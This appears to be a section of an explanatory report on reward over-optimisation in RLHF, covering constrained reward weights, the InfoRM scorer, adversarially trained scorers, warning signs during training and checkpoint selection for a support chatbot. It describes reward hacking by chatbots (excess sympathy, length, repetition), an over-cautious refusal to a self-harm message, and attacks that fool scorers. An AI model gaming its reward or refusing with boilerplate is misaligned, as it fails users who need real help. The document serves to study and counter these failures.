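In one trial, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity to estimate true quality. As training raised either reward, this average rose and then fell. When both rewards were used together, the average was highest at different reward values from those where it peaked for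 each reward separately. A limit found for warmth alone may therefore be wrong once the developer adds a reward for validation.

To enforce the limits, the method adjusts the weight μ on each reward during training. If v is the current average score, θ the target and η a small step size, the update is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta\,(\theta - v)$$

If the target for empathy is 4 out of 6 and η is 0.1, each update raises the weight by 0.15 while the average is 2.5. If the average reaches 5, each update lowers the weight by 0.1. Some versions allow the weight to become negative, in which case extra empathy points reduce the reward.

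Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved their quality measures. The main drawback is that finding the targets takes either several complete runs or repeated quality measurements within one run. For a support chatbot, those measurements would have to be human ratings.

The weights can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplemented the method, found that the weights stayed high for too long after the policy had met its targets, and changed how the method limits them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states that the standard approach guarantees such constraints only on average. An average score is a loose limit for a chatbot, since half the replies could score 6 and half 2 with an average of 4.

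Reshaping the reward keeps the score but reduces the benefit of extreme values. Echo-N1 and COMPEER, two 2025 projects described earlier, tried versions of this. In Echo-N1, reference replies and binary rewards delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. COMPEER restored diversity by reducing the reward for repetition.

The three-reply example shows why reshaping alone has a modest effect. Reply A gives specific help and scores 1, reply B is bland and scores 0, and reply C piles on sympathy and scores 3. A logistic function centred on A's score turns these scores into 0.50, 0.27 and 0.88. For a fair comparison, λ is set so that A gains as much on B as it did with the original scores at λ = 1. C then makes up 9% of replies instead of 12%, and mean quality is 0.41 instead of 0.36. But C still has the highest reward, so training with a weak enough penalty still leads to C. Reshaping does not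 help best-of-n sampling, because it leaves the ranking of the replies unchanged.

### A scorer that compresses each reply

An ordinary scorer calculates its score from thousands of internal values, some of which may record irrelevant details. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a scorer called InfoRM that first compresses each reply into 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise, and then calculates the score from those. For each labelled pair, training maximises

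$$\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; c \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s|x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first part is the usual reward for predicting which reply people preferred, where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The second part is a penalty, where s stands for the compressed numbers and c sets the strength of compression. The penalty is zero when the numbers are standard random noise, which contains no information about the reply. Recording a feature moves them away from that noise. With c = 0.1, shifting one number's average by one unit adds 0.05 to the penalty for each reply, so training tends to discard features that don't improve the predictions by at least that much.

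Compression can't remove a misleading feature that predicts the labels. If the labels usually favour longer replies, the scorer may still encode length despite the penalty for keeping information. But policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter replies than those trained with a standard scorer, so InfoRM did reduce the bias towards length.

The compressed numbers also make it possible to flag unusual replies. Let m be the average of these numbers for replies from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning, and let Σ be their covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new reply is

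$$D^2 = (s-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-m)$$

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a reply's compressed numbers are from the average, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations. Suppose there are only two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply one unit from the average on both has D² = 1 + 100 = 101. If the numbers are normally distributed, D² exceeds 9.2 for only 1% of ordinary replies, so the method flags this one. Miao and colleagues track the share of flagged replies during training and can also subtract a multiple of D from the reward. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty hardly discourages a change from "Hi" to "Hello" if the compressed numbers don't record greetings.

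Researchers tested InfoRM on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots. The table shows how often Llama 2 won and lost when trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Compared with | Helpfulness prompts (won / lost) | Harmlessness prompts (won / lost) |
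|---|---|---|
| Standard scorer | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Standard scorer with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

These differences are large, but the distance penalty matters on the harmlessness prompts. Without it, the Qwen chatbot trained with InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons against one trained with a standard scorer and a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs did not show InfoRM's advantage. For Llama 2, it was 73.7% with InfoRM and 73.6% with the standard scorer.

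Calculating the distance takes only roughly 4,000 to 65,000 operations per reply, although the developer has to train a new scorer. A bigger concern is that GPT-4 also labelled which replies counted as reward hacking, by looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. The replies it flagged appeared as outliers for all four models on 15 datasets, but people did not check the labels.

One published example of reward hacking is an over-cautious reply about self-harm. The chatbot refuses to explain how to self-harm and says that suicide is not a healthy way to cope. It then recommends exercise, time management, seven to nine hours of sleep and a healthy diet, and tells the user that they are loved. It asks no questions and gives no crisis line. This advice would be badly inadequate for someone considering suicide, and the refusal would baffle a customer who had only written "this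 refund is killing me".

Distance measures how unusual a reply is, not whether it is good, so it can't separate good outliers from bad ones. If the fine-tuned model rarely saw crisis messages, an excellent reply to one could be an outlier, and the penalty would discourage it. A support team would need clinicians to review flagged replies to crisis messages before using the distance in training.

### Training scorers on misleading text

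In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) treat the policy as an attacker that searches for weaknesses in the scorer. In one attack, a program repeatedly edits a rejected reply until it scores higher than the preferred one. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good reply and succeeds if the score rises.

They made scorers more resistant by creating an altered copy y′ of each reply y during training and adding a multiple of this penalty to the loss:

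$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the original reply scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.25 when the damaged copy scores 0.9 and zero when it scores 0.3. The strongest overall method combined several kinds of edit with small changes to the scorer's internal representation of words. The table shows how often attacks of up to 512 rounds of editing succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter scorer.

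| Attack | Ordinary scorer | Adversarially trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word changes chosen using the scorer's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The researchers then trained Llama chatbots against both kinds of scorer. With the adversarially trained scorers, the chatbots tended to stay closer to the reference model, measured by KL divergence per token. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 1,774 prompts. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.02, it chose the chatbot trained against the adversarially trained scorer 45.8% of the time and the other 38.9%. At λ = 0.01, the figures were 46.5% and 42.5%. Both differences were statistically significant but modest.

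A stronger version of the training gave the scorer a worse validation loss than the ordinary scorer, yet the chatbot trained against it still beat the one trained against the ordinary scorer. A developer relying on validation loss would have rejected a useful scorer.

Creating and scoring altered copies adds computation to training, although Tamber and colleagues limited this by choosing one kind of edit at random for each reply. They also stress that no method gave complete protection. Most of their edits damage the text, whereas a policy trained for empathy is more likely to exploit a scorer with fluent, generic sympathy. The inserted sentence is the closest match, and a team could adapt it by adding "That must be so hard" to replies that don't need it. Tamber and colleagues also describe a related method, Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find poor replies with high scores and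 uses them as training examples. But when Baldo's group trained their counselling scorer on added pairs aimed at known exploits, most of the exploits the policy then found were new.

### Warning signs during training

Some of these studies also measured changes that could warn a developer to stop training. Researchers noticed three of the six signs in the table only when they looked back at a run.

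| Sign | What researchers observed | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outlying replies | It rose sharply late in training with standard scorers | Tested as a signal to stop |
| KL divergence | Gold reward followed a regular curve as it grew | Tested as a predictor within one method, using gold scores |
| Gap between the training scorer and another judge | The gap widened as training continued | Noticed afterwards |
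| Disagreement among scorers | Variance grew 2.5-fold to threefold | Used as a penalty, not as a signal to stop |
| Length | Summaries doubled, and Echo-N1's replies reached the maximum length | Noticed afterwards |
| Diversity or entropy (how varied the output is) | It fell in Echo-N1 and COMPEER | Noticed afterwards, then built into COMPEER's reward |

The share of outlying replies has been tested in the most practical setting. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training Llama 2 against a standard scorer. GPT-4 rated the resulting chatbot substantially better than one trained for the full run, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. The test covered one model and two datasets. Karwowski's stopping rule, described earlier, also prevented declines, but only in small artificial environments.

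KL divergence helps detect over-optimisation only after a developer has measured quality at several points, because Gao and colleagues found that it doesn't measure optimisation reliably across methods. A sudden jump in KL is still a good reason to read some of the chatbot's replies.

The gap between the training scorer's scores and a second judge's depends heavily on which judge the developer chooses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that scorers that shared pretraining with the training scorer overrated the replies it scored highly. A judge not trained on the same comparisons also revealed more reward hacking than one that was. A second scorer built from the same base model and data could therefore miss much of the problem. A gap doesn't prove that quality is falling, since Anthropic's chatbot kept improving for some time while its score rose faster.

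Length can be a misleading sign of over-optimisation, because longer replies are sometimes better and the models trained to summarise accurately went wrong by writing shorter summaries. A proper test of any warning sign would use some training runs to choose an alarm level, then count false alarms and missed declines in quality on new runs, with people judging the quality.

### Choosing a checkpoint for a support chatbot

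Moskovitz and colleagues say that stopping training when fresh human ratings start to fall is simple but expensive. The procedure below shows how a support team could do this at a manageable cost. It is based on the evidence but has not itself been tested. A checkpoint is a copy of the chatbot saved during training.

The team would save checkpoints from one run at KL divergences of about 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, which are evenly spaced in the square root of KL. It would save another whenever the length, diversity or share of outlying replies changed suddenly. Before any customer used these checkpoints, specialists would test them on difficult cases, including crisis messages, and remove any that gave dangerous replies.

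The team would then assign customers to the remaining checkpoints at random. People similar to the customers would compare whole conversations with ones from the starting model, because sympathy that is repeated across a conversation may look fine in a single reply. They would not know which checkpoint had produced each conversation or what its empathy score was. The team would also check a week later whether each problem had been solved, using payment records where possible rather than the chatbot's statement that it had sent a refund.

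With 300 conversations per checkpoint, the results might look like these invented figures:

| KL (nats) | Empathy score (0–6) | Raters who preferred it to the starting model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | – | 70% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 57% | 73% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 63% | 78% |
| 9 | 4.2 | 66% | 77% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 64% | 71% |
| 25 | 5.6 | 55% | 62% |

The last checkpoint has the highest empathy score and solves the fewest problems. Raters like the checkpoint at 9 nats best, but the one at 4 nats solves slightly more problems. The difference is one point, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the team can't yet tell which of the two solves more.

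Picking the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy results also overestimates its quality, just as picking the highest-scoring reply does. If all six checkpoints truly solved 70% of problems, the best of them would still appear to solve about 73% on average. The team should therefore compare the two leading checkpoints again on new conversations. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% requires about 1,250 conversations per checkpoint. If there is still no clear difference, the checkpoint at 4 nats is the safer choice, because it has moved less from the starting model and has had less opportunity to develop rare failures.

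The team should also report results separately for customers who are distressed, angry or mistaken about the refund policy. If the team uses the raters' comparisons to refit the scorer, it needs new comparisons to evaluate the next chatbot. Changing the scorer, algorithm or penalty could move the peak, so the team would have to measure it again after any such change.
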